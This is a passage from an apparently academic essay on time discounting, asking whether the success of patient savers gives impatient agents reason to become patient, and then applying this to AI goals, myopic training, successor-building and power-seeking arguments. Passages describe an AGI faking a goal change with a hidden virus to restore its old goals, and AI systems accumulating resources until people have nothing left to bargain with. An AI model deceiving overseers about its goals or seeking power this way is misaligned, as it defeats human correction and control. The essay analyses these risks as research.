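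They also consider the objection that if the changed agent's behaviour would be better by the old standards, the agent could behave that way without changing. They answer that the change can itself be part of the best behaviour, as when a gunman with a brain scanner will shoot anyone who keeps their present utility function. The argument about Ida assumed that she could already choose any course open to her changed self. In these cases she can't, because other people offer the course only to someone who has changed.

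Software may meet the observability condition more easily than people do. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could show others its code, or that a group of AGIs could submit their code to a program that revealed only their utility functions. But an agent gains even more if it can fool others into thinking it has changed. For example, it might hide a virus that will later restore its old goals. Once its goals have changed, the agent won't want the old ones back, so it will spend resources searching for the virus. Its partners will worry about the virus too, which makes them less willing to reward the change.

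A change that is worthwhile on its own can also lead to another that isn't. Suppose Ida moves to a δ of 0.97 in return for a fortune 80 per cent larger, a good deal by her present objective. Once she is patient, someone offers her a further 60 per cent to move to 0.99. By her new objective, spending like someone at 0.99 costs her the equivalent of about 36 per cent of her wealth, so the second deal is barely worth taking. By her original objective, the two deals together leave her with the equivalent of about 68 per cent of her original fortune. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could guard against this by including in the first change a strong dislike of any later change that its original goals would reject.

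### Promises that have to last

Unlike a negotiation, a long partnership requires lasting patience or a substitute for it. Suppose two partners each earn 3 units a round if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. A partner who cheats an honest one gets 5 that round, but then neither trusts the other again and both cheat in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, honesty is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so honesty is worth at least as much as cheating only if δ is at least 0.5. Kochov and Song (2020), in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, write that the usual reason patient players can cooperate is that future punishments outweigh the short-term gain from cheating.

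A partner with a δ of 0.4 would cheat at once, so anyone who knows this will refuse to cooperate with him. He then earns 1 a round, worth 1.67 in total by his objective. If he visibly and permanently raised his δ to 0.5, he could earn 3 a round, worth 5 by his original objective. If he only pretended to change and then cheated, he would get 5.67 by that same objective.

So he has a reason to appear patient, but a reason to be patient only if he can't fake it. He would also have no reason to raise his discount factor above 0.5. A contract that fined him 0.7 units for cheating would work as well, and he could keep his current discount factor.

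Becoming as patient as one's partner can even destroy opportunities for trade. Kochov and Song note that in a symmetric repeated game with standard preferences, players who share a discount factor gain nothing from borrowing and lending over time. When discount factors differ, both players can benefit if the impatient one takes more now and gives more back later, but it is hard to make him give it back. Kochov and Song discuss a result by Lehrer and Pauzner on the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as this partnership. An efficient arrangement would eventually give the impatient player less than he could guarantee himself by refusing to cooperate. He would then walk away, so the players can't sustain full efficiency however patient they both are. An impatient player who wants the early benefits of such a trade needs some way to make himself repay.

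### Wanting to be ahead, or to survive

Ida might care about rank for its own sake. Suppose she gets an extra b units of utility in every year in which she is at least as rich as Peter. She can keep level with him by saving 97 per cent of her wealth each year, which lowers her total utility under her original objective by 5.3 units. The bonuses from next year on add up to 9b after she discounts them. She should therefore keep level if b is more than about 0.59, the utility she would gain in a single year by spending 80 per cent more.

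In that case she has a reason to save more, but she can do so with a δ of 0.90. Her objective now includes the wish to be ahead, and saving 97 per cent is the best plan for meeting it. She will still agree with the plan next year, so she would gain nothing by changing her discount factor.

If she wanted merely to survive, in the sense that her share of wealth never tends to zero, she would have to change very little. She could follow her present plan for a hundred years and then save like Peter. Her share would then stay at about 0.06 per cent. By her objective, this would be as bad as losing $14 of her million today. But in year one hundred she could put off saving for another century, at a similarly trivial cost relative to her wealth, and so on for ever. An aim that concerns only the infinite future gives her no reason to start in any particular year. To be sure of surviving, she would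 need a trust that locked up the money at a fixed date.

A trust might also help if she discounted her own consumption but not some distant event she cared about. Suppose she wants to leave a legacy in year one hundred and always gives it a weight of 1. Her consumption in year fifty has a weight of 0.005 today, so she would now give up 194 units of it for one unit of legacy. When year fifty arrives, she will give up only one unit. She would be in much the same position as Tom, with a later self who will abandon her plan. Her best response is to put money out of that self's reach. A higher δ wouldn't by itself restore the weights she has now.

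### Threats that arrive soon

If patient rivals could use their wealth to hurt Ida, she would have to take them seriously, but how much she should spend on protection depends on when they would act. Suppose she knows that someone will take half her fortune on a certain date unless she buys protection today. With logarithmic utility, the most she should pay is a fraction 1 − 2^(−δ^T) of her wealth, where δ is her annual discount factor and T is the number of years until the theft.

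| Years until the theft | Most Ida would pay | Most Peter would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 48% |
| 10 | 21% | 40% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14% |

Ida and Peter would pay almost the same for protection against a theft two years away. If protection cost 10 per cent of wealth, Ida would buy it against any theft up to seventeen years away, even with her current discount factor, and Peter would buy it against any theft up to sixty-one years away. Ida would not buy it against a theft in year fifty, which is the right choice given her objective.

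So she has a reason to defend herself against a near threat, but very little reason to do anything about a distant one. Neither threat gives her a reason to discount the future less, unless the thief picks his victims by their discount factors. If he avoided patient people because they hire better guards, looking patient would protect her, and the same conditions would apply to her as to Sam's delegate.

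Miller and colleagues describe an environment in which the threat is always near. Many AGIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, and any that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. Each can get more resources by giving more weight to goals that make others treat it well, such as staying loyal to its allies. If they can't agree to limit this, every survivor ends up giving almost all of its weight to influencing other agents. A paperclip maximizer could rationally accept this change, because it will make more paperclips if it survives with a small interest in them than if it dies.

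The strength of the reason in this case depends on how soon the agents who fall behind die. If Ida could live past year sixty only by becoming patient today, the change would protect years that carry about 0.2 per cent of the total weight in her objective. The pressure is even weaker in the models of long-run wealth, because an impatient agent's share of wealth can shrink for centuries without anyone attacking the agent.

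### Paying to become patient

Becker and Mulligan (1997) developed a model in which people deliberately reduce how much they discount future utility. A consumer can spend resources S on making the future more vivid, for instance by spending time imagining it. Her discount factor δ(S) rises with S, but each extra dollar raises it by less than the one before. She chooses S together with her consumption to maximize

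u(c₀) + δ(S)·u(c₁) + δ(S)²·u(c₂) + …

knowing that whatever she spends on S leaves less to consume. She stops when another dollar would do as much for this sum if she consumed it. The more utility she expects in future, the more she gains from giving it extra weight, so a rich person has more reason to invest in patience than a poor one, and someone likely to die young has less.

Stern (2006), in *Endogenous Time Preference and Optimal Growth*, built a growth model along these lines and found that it was time-consistent. An agent can therefore invest in its own patience without coming into conflict with its later selves the way Tom does.

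The difficulty is that the sum uses the discount factor she will have *after* the effort. Suppose Ida gets 1 unit of utility every year. At a δ of 0.90 the total is 10 units, and at 0.97 it is 33.3, although nothing in her life has changed. If she got −1 unit every year, the same increase in patience would lower the total from −10 to −33.3, and she would make an effort to become less patient instead.

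The hedonistic agent makes the same mistake when it evaluates its future with the utility function it will have then. If Ida did this, with logarithmic utility measured in single dollars, she would pay up to $999,500 of her $1 million to become as patient as Peter. Paying that much would leave her $500 to live on, starting at $15 a year. By her current objective, that would be disastrous, and paying anything for a change in her discount factor alone would be a loss.

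The model makes better sense if Ida's present discount factor doesn't reflect what she cares about. Perhaps she gives year fifty little weight only because she has never been able to picture it, and would value it as Peter does if she could. Time spent imagining old age would then correct a mistake, and she could measure the gain by the objective she would have if she saw the future clearly. This gives her a reason to think harder about the future, but doing so might not make her more patient, since she could picture year fifty clearly and still prefer to enjoy herself now.

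Alternatively, Ida's objective may already include patience. Kochov and Song study preferences of the form v = g(a) + β(a)·v′, where g(a) is the utility of today's action a, v′ is the value of everything that follows, and β(a) is a discount factor that depends on the action. Someone with these preferences can prefer an action partly because it raises β, without any change in her objective. If Ida had such preferences, her own aims could give her a reason to give up something to become more patient. How much she should give up would depend on g, β and the value of her own future, not on Peter's fortune.

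## Whether impatience is irrational on other grounds

Peter's fortune gives Ida no reason to become patient, but she might still be making a mistake. Philosophers criticized impatience long before economists asked who ends up with the wealth. Plato compared it to thinking that things are smaller because they are further away. His comparison doesn't fit Ida, who knows exactly what her consumption in year fifty will be like and still gives it little weight. The arguments that do apply to her, like Sidgwick's, don't depend on who ends up rich.

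### Whether the date of a benefit can matter

Sidgwick held that a "mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reasonable ground for caring more about one moment than another. The political philosopher John Rawls, whom Parfit (1984) quotes in *Rationality and Time*, likewise wrote that temporal position "is not a reason for favouring one moment over another". Philosophers call this ideal temporal neutrality. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, sets out the main argument for it in steps, roughly as follows:

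1. A rational agent's preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences.
2. Whether an experience comes soon or much later is an arbitrary difference.
3. An impatient agent's preferences respond to that difference.
4. So impatience is irrational.

This argument applies equally to exponential discounters, so Ida cannot answer it by pointing out that she discounts at a constant rate and sticks to her plans.

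*‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* explains that believers in temporal neutrality also think an arbitrary preference of this kind leaves you with less pleasure overall. For Ida, the loss depends on how many years we count. If every year has equal weight, her plan is still ahead of Peter's after thirty-three years. After fifty, it is behind by about 32 points, as if she had followed his plan but spent 47 per cent less every year.

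A neutral person may still spend more in some years than in others. If Ida were neutral and knew she would live for exactly fifty years, she would spend $20,000 in the first year and 5 per cent more each year after that, reaching about $218,000 in the last. If she lived for ever, she would have no best plan, because whatever fraction she saved, a slightly higher one would eventually give her more utility. The argument would still give her a reason to weigh the years equally, but she would need a further principle to decide what to spend.

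Its second premise depends on what "arbitrary" means. Sullivan (2018), in *Time Biases*, also requires rational preferences to ignore arbitrary differences, and Podgorski follows her in calling a difference arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. Preferring chocolate to vanilla isn't arbitrary if you enjoy the taste more. Ida can't defend preferring an earlier dinner this way, since she would enjoy a dinner in year fifty as much as the same dinner tonight.

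She could also deny that basic preferences need reasons, or say that rationality permits a preference when there is no reason for or against it. Or she could say that her own desires supply the reason, because an early dinner satisfies them better than a late one. Podgorski concludes that the argument suits people who believe both that rationality requires us to want what is valuable and that value doesn't depend on what we want.

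### Proximus and the self-interested man

Ida's choices might seem irrational simply because they are bad for her. Parfit tested this idea with an imaginary man called Proximus, who cares more about the near future just because it is near. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and has no wish to be different. He often postpones a pain even though he knows that the delay will make it much worse.

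The natural objection to Proximus is that a pain hurts just as much when it comes later. Parfit thought this was by far the best objection, but pointed out that someone who believes in pure self-interest can't use it, because a pain also hurts just as much when it is someone else's. If Ida has to count utility in year fifty equally because it is just as good then, it seems she also has to count Peter's utility equally with her own. A thoroughgoing altruist can accept that. Anyone who thinks Ida may put herself first has to explain why it matters who gets a benefit but not when they get it.

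Parfit also thought that an attitude could be bad for us without being irrational. Grief makes people unhappy, but a bereaved person still has reason to grieve. We also can't show that Ida's impatience is bad for her on balance without deciding how much each year should count, and Proximus would dispute any answer that gave every year equal weight.

### Regret and the past

Another objection is that Ida will later regret what she did. Much of that regret would trouble anyone who had spent money, because it comes from future bias, the tendency to care less about an experience once it is over.

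Future bias is very common. In one of Parfit's examples, you wake up in hospital, unable to remember whether you had a very painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a very painful one-hour operation later today. Most people would hope that they had already had the long one, although this would mean more pain in their lives overall.

In *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Event*, Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021) describe a traditional "hybrid view" on which it is irrational to favour the near future over the far future but acceptable to favour the future over the past. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue that anyone who rejects the first bias should also reject the second.

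Podgorski reports an example from Greene and Sullivan in which Jack wins a free dinner that he can have on any night this week. If he has it on Monday, he will wish on Tuesday that it were still to come, and he can avoid this regret only by waiting until the last possible night. Greene and Sullivan hold that someone with full information may rationally choose options she will never regret over ones she knows she will regret. On this principle, Jack could rationally wait until the last night even if the food would be worse by then. They find this absurd and blame his future bias.

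If they are right, it is harder to argue from regret that Ida's impatience is irrational. Someone who thinks future bias is irrational can't appeal to a regret that depends on it. The older Ida might instead regret her plan because she has come to weigh all years equally. But her regret would then show a mistake only if equal weights are correct, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

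Regret can also be a bad guide. Podgorski discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew in which you must take one of two pills before dessert. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, but you get the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, though you hate the ice cream slightly less, and you get the ice cream. Only the second choice is free of regret, but it means eating something you hate.

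Tom Dougherty offered a different argument against future bias in 2011. In Podgorski's version, a patient will have either a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday, with equal chances. She dislikes risk, so beforehand she takes a nasty-tasting pill that shortens the Monday operation by ten minutes and lengthens the Wednesday one by ten. On Tuesday, she has no memory of Monday and cares only about pain still to come. She takes a second nasty-tasting pill, which shortens the Wednesday operation by ten minutes but will give her ten minutes of pain on Wednesday if her operation is already over. The pills' effects cancel out whichever operation she was due to have, so she has tasted both for nothing. Her mistake, if she has made one, comes from ignoring the past and disliking risk, so the case doesn't count against discounting the future.

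### Who can be exploited

Similar arguments do apply to some people who discount the future. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives the example of Alice, who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she agrees to give up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday, she agrees to give up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day. She accepts both trades because she minds a day's delay much more when it is about to begin.

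Nobody could do this to an exponential discounter with a fixed discount factor, because the first trade is attractive only if the daily factor is above two-thirds, and the second only if it is below a quarter. So this argument doesn't apply to Ida as she is.

An impatient agent could be exploited if she became patient. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.90, she would give up 100 units of utility in year two for 92 in year one, because the 100 are worth only 90 to her in year one. If she then took a pill that raised her δ to 0.97, she would give up 95 units in year one to get the 100 back. She would end up with 3 units fewer in year one and the same number in year two. Anyone who thinks that being open to exploitation is irrational should therefore count this against becoming patient.

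Podgorski doubts that exploitation shows irrationality. A trader can take your money in the same way if you prefer apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday, and most people see nothing irrational in valuing career success when young and family later on.

### Ties to one's later self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggested that we can rationally care less about our more distant future because we usually have fewer psychological connections to it. These connections include memories, beliefs, intentions and traits of character, and Parfit thought they are part of what gives us special reason to care about our own futures.

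Ahmed considers this the best justification for discounting but argues that it supports the wrong kind. Some connections, such as memories of ordinary days, fade quickly, while traits of character may last for decades. After a while, most of the remaining connections are durable, so the total falls more slowly.

Suppose half of Ida's connections to her present self fade at 18 per cent a year and the other half at 2 per cent. If she cared about each future year in proportion to the connections remaining, her discount factor for the first year would be 0.90, as it is now. But between years twenty and twenty-one it would be about 0.976, higher than Peter's. If she used the same pattern of weights every year, she would keep changing her plans, and a trader could exploit her as one could exploit Alice.

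So Parfit's defence doesn't justify a constant discount factor of 0.90 unless all of a person's connections fade at the same rate. This removes one justification for Ida's way of discounting, but it doesn't show that she is irrational. To show that, Ahmed's argument would also need the premise that her preference requires a justification.

Podgorski also questions whether weaker connections make pain or pleasure matter less. He imagines that Jekyll needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that will remove his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is active. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the one-hour operation, which seems right. Likewise, Ida may have different opinions in year fifty and remember little of today, but she will still enjoy a good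 dinner.

### Discounting other people's welfare

Everything so far has concerned Ida's own life. If she managed a pension fund and applied a δ of 0.90 to its members' welfare, she would take a unit of utility from each of 190 people in year fifty to give one unit to someone today. Someone who thinks Ida may arrange her own life as she likes can still object to that, because the later pensioners would lose welfare because of a preference that isn't theirs. Parfit's appeal to weaker connections doesn't justify the policy, since those pensioners are no less connected to themselves than today's are.

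Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments when working out how much a nation should save. He made this judgment near the start of the paper that ends with the thrifty families in bliss, and he didn't base it on their success.

Discounting other people's welfare has its most extreme effects over very long periods. The LessWrong post *Rationalists don’t care about the future* imagines a civilization that spreads through the galaxy at the speed of light. The number of stars it has reached grows roughly with the square of time, but exponential discounting reduces the value of later years faster than that. If the weight halves every ten years, about 95 per cent of the total value falls within the first 91 years. (The post puts the share of everything after the first ten years at only 3.3 per cent, but by its own formula this is the share of the first ten years.)

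Some commenters thought the result refuted exponential discounting, but according to the post, a person can dislike an outcome and still discount exponentially. That is true of people's actual preferences, but whether one generation may apply its discount factor to later generations is a moral question. Ida could accept strict neutrality between generations while remaining impatient about her own dinners.

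### The Humean reply

David Hume denied that reason can condemn a basic preference. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". On a Humean view, Ida could be irrational if her preference rested on a false belief or she chose a poor means to her end. Podgorski notes that Humeans can also criticize conflicting preferences, such as preferring apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples. Ida has none of these faults.

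The same reply also applies to some very odd preferences. Podgorski's example is Garfield, who hates having pain on Mondays. Pain doesn't hurt him more on Mondays, but he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than the same operation with anaesthetic on a Monday. He has this preference about past and future Mondays alike, so no trader can exploit it. If basic preferences are beyond criticism, he is as rational as Ida.

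Parfit thought preferences like Garfield's were clearly irrational and that we should reject any theory that permits them. Someone who agrees can't use Hume to defend Ida, and would instead have to find a difference between caring about Mondays and caring about nearness. Podgorski considers several attempts and finds none convincing.

### What internal and external reasons require

Williams's distinction between internal and external reasons helps show what each side can say to Ida. On his account, she has an internal reason to become patient if she could decide to do so by deliberating soundly from the motives she already has. This deliberation can include correcting false beliefs and imagining an outcome more fully. An external reason would apply to her even if no such deliberation could lead her to act on it.

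Someone who, like Williams, accepts only internal reasons can still ask Ida whether she has really pictured living on $5,900 in year fifty, and whether she cares about her heirs, or about being a prudent person, more than her plan reflects. If her answers reveal a motive that patience would serve, she has a reason to change. Otherwise, her critic can dislike her way of living, and even call it imprudent, but can't say she has overlooked a reason.

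A believer in external reasons can go further, and tell her that her utility in year fifty is worth as much as her utility today whether or not she cares about it. The argument might run:

1. Utility in a person's life is equally valuable whenever it occurs.
2. Everyone has reason to care about the parts of their own life in proportion to their value.
3. So Ida has reason to care about year fifty as much as about this year.

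The first premise is a claim about value. If we replace it with the fact that patient people end up owning nearly everything, the conclusion no longer follows. To repair the argument, we would have to add a premise, either that a large share of wealth is valuable in itself or that wealth tends to go to people who weigh the years correctly.

Neither addition is plausible. If Peter's money burned, Ida would own all of their combined wealth, but nobody would be better off. And a higher δ wins in the market whether or not it is closer to the correct weight.

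A believer in external reasons might think that Ida's poverty in year fifty is bad because she will need medicine she can't afford. That would be a good premise about value, but it concerns what her money could buy her, which doesn't depend on how much Peter has.

Believing in external reasons doesn't commit anyone to temporal neutrality either. Dale Dorsey, whose view Podgorski discusses, has argued that people may favour their nearer selves much as they may favour friends and family. Podgorski replies that the usual grounds for favouring friends, such as gratitude and shared experiences, don't distinguish next year's self from the self fifty years from now. But if Dorsey is right, Ida could believe that some reasons don't depend on her desires and still be entitled to discount her own future.

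## What selection for patience can and cannot show about the goals of AI systems

In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that "what natural selection selects for is patience", and that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who already care what happens then. He expected preferences about one's own near future to lose nearly all their influence.

He based part of his case on the kind of market in which Peter outlasts Ida, but he expected the pattern to hold beyond markets. People who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. In politics, they will use their influence to shape the government of the next century, while others use theirs to win today.

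History shows little sign of selection for patience, and Christiano offered two explanations. Animals, including people, mostly follow urges and habits and seldom work backwards from a distant outcome. People also can't pass on their values accurately. Children disagree with their parents, and a foundation that lasts for generations gradually takes on the values of the staff it can hire. Machine intelligence could remove both obstacles, because software might plan far ahead and its builders might control exactly what it values.

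Christiano didn't think selection would favour selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both have reason to gather resources first. He was optimistic because he expected people's long-term preferences, with their near-term interests set aside, to look much like the moral views they profess.

### A small minority that grows faster

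Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, reconstructs the argument from three premises: people who care most about the future will have disproportionate influence over it, their values are close to Christiano's, and a future shaped by such people will be good. Crawford disputes all three, starting from a standard equation for how groups spread through a population:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

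Here x_i is the share of group i, f_i is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate. A group's share rises whenever it spreads faster than average. With only two groups, if one always spreads faster by at least some fixed amount, its share tends to 1. If the difference in rates is constant, its share follows the same S-shaped curve as wealth shares in complete markets.

In Crawford's main example, the far-sighted group starts at 1 per cent of the population and spreads 10 per cent faster than the rest. Crawford says it reaches 5 per cent within seven steps, but with rates of 1.1 and 1 the equation gives only about 2 per cent by then. It reaches 5 per cent after about seventeen steps and half the population after forty-six, or 460 years if a step is a decade.

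The equation assumes that far-sighted groups grow faster, so it can't show that they do. It also can't show what those groups want. Crawford adds a group of fanatics who care just as much about the distant future but have terrible plans for it. The fanatics start at 0.2 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.8, while the people who share Christiano's values start at 1 per cent and spread at 1.5, and everyone else spreads at 1. The share of people with Christiano's values rises to just over 20 per cent, then falls as the fanatics take over. Patient people still prevail in this example, but few would call the resulting future good.

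Crawford also doubts that caring about the future brings influence over it. People who think carefully about the long term know how uncertain the effects of their actions are and how wrong their values might be, so they may hesitate to do anything drastic. Short-sighted people can act boldly for short-term reasons and have lasting effects. This objection doesn't apply to Peter, whose fortune grows because he spends less of it. It is stronger in politics and technology, where a single bold act can matter more than decades of saving.

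### Four routes to patient AI systems

Suppose that AI systems with low discount rates eventually control most of the resources that AI systems hold. This could happen in several ways, and the argument that Ida has no reason to change applies differently to each.

| Route | Does the argument about individual choice block it? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent lowers its own discount rate | Yes, apart from the exceptions | The ability to rewrite its goals, and either a conflict with its later selves or a reward for changing |
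| Patient agents outgrow the others | No | Differences in patience, accurate copying, agents that keep what they earn, secure property and enough time |
| Developers or training favour far-sighted systems | No | Candidates that differ, and a process that selects for concern about the future |
| Agents build patient successors | Only if the builder is impatient and knows what it is building | Builders that can set a successor's goals, and successors that control resources |

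In an online exchange about AI systems that discount the future, two participants talked past each other. One said an AI that wants results now will not make itself patient, because then it wouldn't get results now. The other answered that an AI that fails to optimize the universe as well as possible will be replaced by one that does, but admitted they couldn't set out the argument clearly.

A company could replace a trading program whose discount factor, δ, is 0.90 per day with one whose δ is 0.99. The company's software would then be more patient, but neither program would have changed its own discount factor.

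The prospect of replacement makes little difference. If the first program gets the same utility every day, the days after the thirtieth carry about 4 per cent of the total weight in its objective, so it would give up at most 4 per cent of its daily utility to stay in use. It would have a reason to become patient only if the company could tell real patience from a good imitation and the change reduced its daily utility by less than that.

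The second participant's argument also depends on what "as well as possible" means. The new program does worse than the old one by the old one's objective. The company replaces the old program because it prefers the new one, so the outcome depends on a developer's choice, and the forecast is only as good as our information about what developers want.

### When reflection might favour the long term

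Some people expect an agent's own thinking to make it more patient. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post about designing AI systems that ignore the long term, doubted that such a system would stay short-sighted, since long-term values "seem likely to win out upon serial reasoning".

For an agent like Ida, more reasoning only confirms her current plan. Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right that rationality doesn't require her to keep her goals, she has no reason to move towards patience in particular.

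The comment is more plausible for an agent with mixed motives. Suppose one part of its objective cares only about the current day, and another part gives each day 0.99 times the weight of the day before. If the two parts count equally, today has a weight of 2, tomorrow 0.99 and the day after about 0.98. Today gets extra weight over every later day, which is the same pattern that stops Tom from doing his chore. Like Tom, this agent wants its later selves to be more patient than they will be if it does nothing, and it may rewrite them if it can. It would then act on its long-term values, but its reason for the change is that its selves disagree, and it would have that reason even if patient agents always went bankrupt.

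### Software that outgrows other software

Christiano's forecast fits the second route best, because no agent has to become more patient. AI systems could meet one of that route's conditions better than families do, because a copy of a program can have exactly the same discount factor as the original.

The other conditions are harder to meet. If a company runs a million copies of one model and they all discount at the same rate, selection has no differences in patience to act on. A trading program's profits normally go to its owner, who decides how much to reinvest. If the owner withdraws every gain, the fund stays the same size however patient the program is, so selection acts on the patience of owners.

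Even a patient agent may spend quickly if its property is insecure. Suppose an AI system has Peter's δ of 0.97 and its own account, but there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone shuts it down and takes the money. If it cares only about what it does while it is running, it will weight next year at 0.97 × 0.90, or about 0.87. It will spend a larger share of its wealth than Ida does and fall behind her for as long as her account stays safe.

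Time is another obstacle. If two annual discount rates differ by one percentage point, the less patient side takes about 460 years to fall from half the wealth to 1 per cent. A fall that large within five years would require a gap of about 92 points. Gaps of that size are possible if software discounts by the day. Even a gap of 0.1 points a day adds up to 36.5 points a year, which would bring the less patient program down to 1 per cent in about thirteen years. But a company may replace both programs long before then.

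### What developers might choose

Developers can produce patient systems much faster than a market can, because they don't have to wait for patient agents to accumulate wealth. They only need to prefer such systems and know how to make them. For example, a bank that wants software to manage pensions may select a model because it gives good advice about the next forty years.

Whether developers will prefer patient systems in general is a separate question. In a second online discussion, a critic asked one participant whether he realized that agents with lower discount rates than his would determine almost the entire future. He said he did, and that this was one reason to give AI systems a high discount rate, because patient agents are hard to control through market incentives. The critic replied that trying to pay a machine to behave was hopeless, since it would soon have all the resources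 and people would have nothing left to bargain with. The participant answered that a machine with a high discount rate would spend its resources, much as Ida does.

The critic thought the machine's power mattered more than its discounting, and that its builders should make sure it had the right goals. That warning seems sound for very powerful systems, which may not need to save for decades before they can take what they want. Still, the exchange shows that the success of patient agents can give a *developer* a reason to build impatient ones. Anyone forecasting that AI systems will become patient therefore has to allow for people who read the forecast and try to prevent that outcome.

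### Training for a button

Preventing it may be difficult. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers agents that care only about the present step (δ = 0). In its main example, pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current training episode (one run of a task) and −10 in the next, so an agent that cares only about the current episode should press it.

Whether training produces such an agent depends on how it assigns credit. Suppose a program goes through a hundred episodes. If training strengthens whatever earns reward within each episode, it will strengthen pressing, which always earns 1 immediately. If developers instead train many versions of the program and keep the one with the highest total score, they will keep a version that never presses. That version scores 0, while one that always presses scores 100 − 990 = −890. A commenter on the post expected a similar difference between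 training that rewards individual actions and selection among whole policies.

The version that never presses the button might care about later episodes, or it might just have become averse to the button. The post points out that an agent can have the goal of leaving the button alone without caring about the future, so the behaviour doesn't show which goal training has produced.

Even an agent with a δ of 0 might leave the button alone because of its beliefs. If it thinks the agent in the previous episode reasons exactly as it does, it may take its own choice as evidence of what that agent did. It would then expect a total of 1 − 10 = −9 for the current episode if it presses, and 0 if it refrains. In another version, the penalty falls only on agents after the thousandth step. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on should refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance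 that it is past the thousandth. In both cases the agent behaves patiently to increase its reward in the present step.

### Whether training produces long-term aims

Some people think AI systems will develop long-term aims even if nobody asks for them. In a third online discussion, one participant argued that a search for programs that are good at thinking about the long term will mostly find programs that also care about it, because nobody knows how to separate the two. Another replied that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so an AI could always choose one paperclip now over a hundred in a minute. The first participant agreed that such an agent was possible but called it very unnatural.

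This disagreement is about what training tends to produce. Ida can calculate her bank balance for the next fifty years and still give the fiftieth year little weight, so an agent can think about the distant future without caring much about it. But her example doesn't show how often training will produce such agents. The models of long-run wealth don't show this either, because they assume people's discount factors rather than explain where they come from.

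Training on long tasks could favour some patience. Suppose a program gets its only reward for finishing a task of a thousand steps. With a δ of 0.90 per step, that reward is worth practically nothing at the start, so any small distraction will outweigh it. With a δ of 0.999, it is worth 37 per cent of its full value. If distractions are available, developers who keep the programs that finish will therefore tend to keep patient ones. But a program that gave no weight to anything after the thousandth step would finish just as reliably as one that gave weight to the next million years. Such training can therefore favour patience over the length of the task without favouring any concern for what comes later.

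Another participant suggested that a rational agent's discount rate should match reality, for example the real rate of interest. That is good advice for trading money, but it doesn't determine how much the agent should care about the future for its own sake.

### Building a successor

An agent that builds another has to decide what the new one will want. If Ida could design the software to manage her fortune from next year, she would want it to spend a tenth of the balance each year, so she would give it a δ of 0.90 or an instruction with the same effect. The argument about her own discount factor applies here with little change, because she judges what the software will do by her present objective.

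An impatient agent might choose a patient successor if the successor had to bargain for her, or if a patient one would be more useful in the near future. She might also get a patient one by accident, because builders who can't control the goals of what they build may end up with successors that are more or less patient than they are.

Patient agents have much more reason to build successors that last. Suppose a successor would bring its builder 1 unit of utility a year forever, starting in year fifty. Peter would give up as much as 7.3 units today to build it, while Ida would give up only 0.05. This is Christiano's point about having children, and it suggests that long-lived successors would come mostly from patient builders. But those successors are patient because their builders already were. This is therefore another form of growth by patient agents. It needs the same conditions, and the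 builders must also know how to pass on their goals.

### What would help an agent and what it will pursue

Patience matters to people who worry about AI systems seeking power, because the benefits of power often come late. Suppose a project lowers an agent's utility by 1 unit now and raises it by 0.2 units a year forever, starting in year ten. Those later gains are worth 4.9 units now to Peter, who is patient, and 0.7 to Ida, who is impatient, so he starts the project and she doesn't.

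Gallow argues that something may be valuable for an agent to *have* even if it isn't rational for the agent to *pursue* it. People often confuse these two claims. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to get it, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve her own mind would only delay the milk.

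Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, draws the same distinction. He says that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that an argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

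Peter's fortune is like Gallow's billion dollars. Ida would be glad to find $2.5 million in her account in year fifty, but by her own objective it isn't worth the wait. More intelligence wouldn't change this, because her main drawback is the waiting itself. Someone might still claim that an intelligent enough agent could acquire wealth with few drawbacks. Gallow answers claims like this by pointing out that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know that the drawbacks are small without knowing what the agent wants.

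A higher discount factor does even worse than wealth by this test. Money would be useful to her if she could get it for nothing, but a δ of 0.97 would be bad for her even if she gave up nothing to get it, because she would then spend in a way that scores lower by her present objective.

Gallow asked which choices a superintelligence with randomly selected desires would tend to make. He found biases towards keeping those desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. In the models of long-run wealth, patient agents win by saving resources, so anyone who expects AI systems to win that way needs to know something about their goals first.

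Thorstad complains that many theorems about power-seeking assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Such theorems can show at most that designers ought to use some judgment, but we want to know what will happen given the judgment they do use. The same complaint applies to forecasts of patient AI that rely on selection alone.

### Asking language models about money

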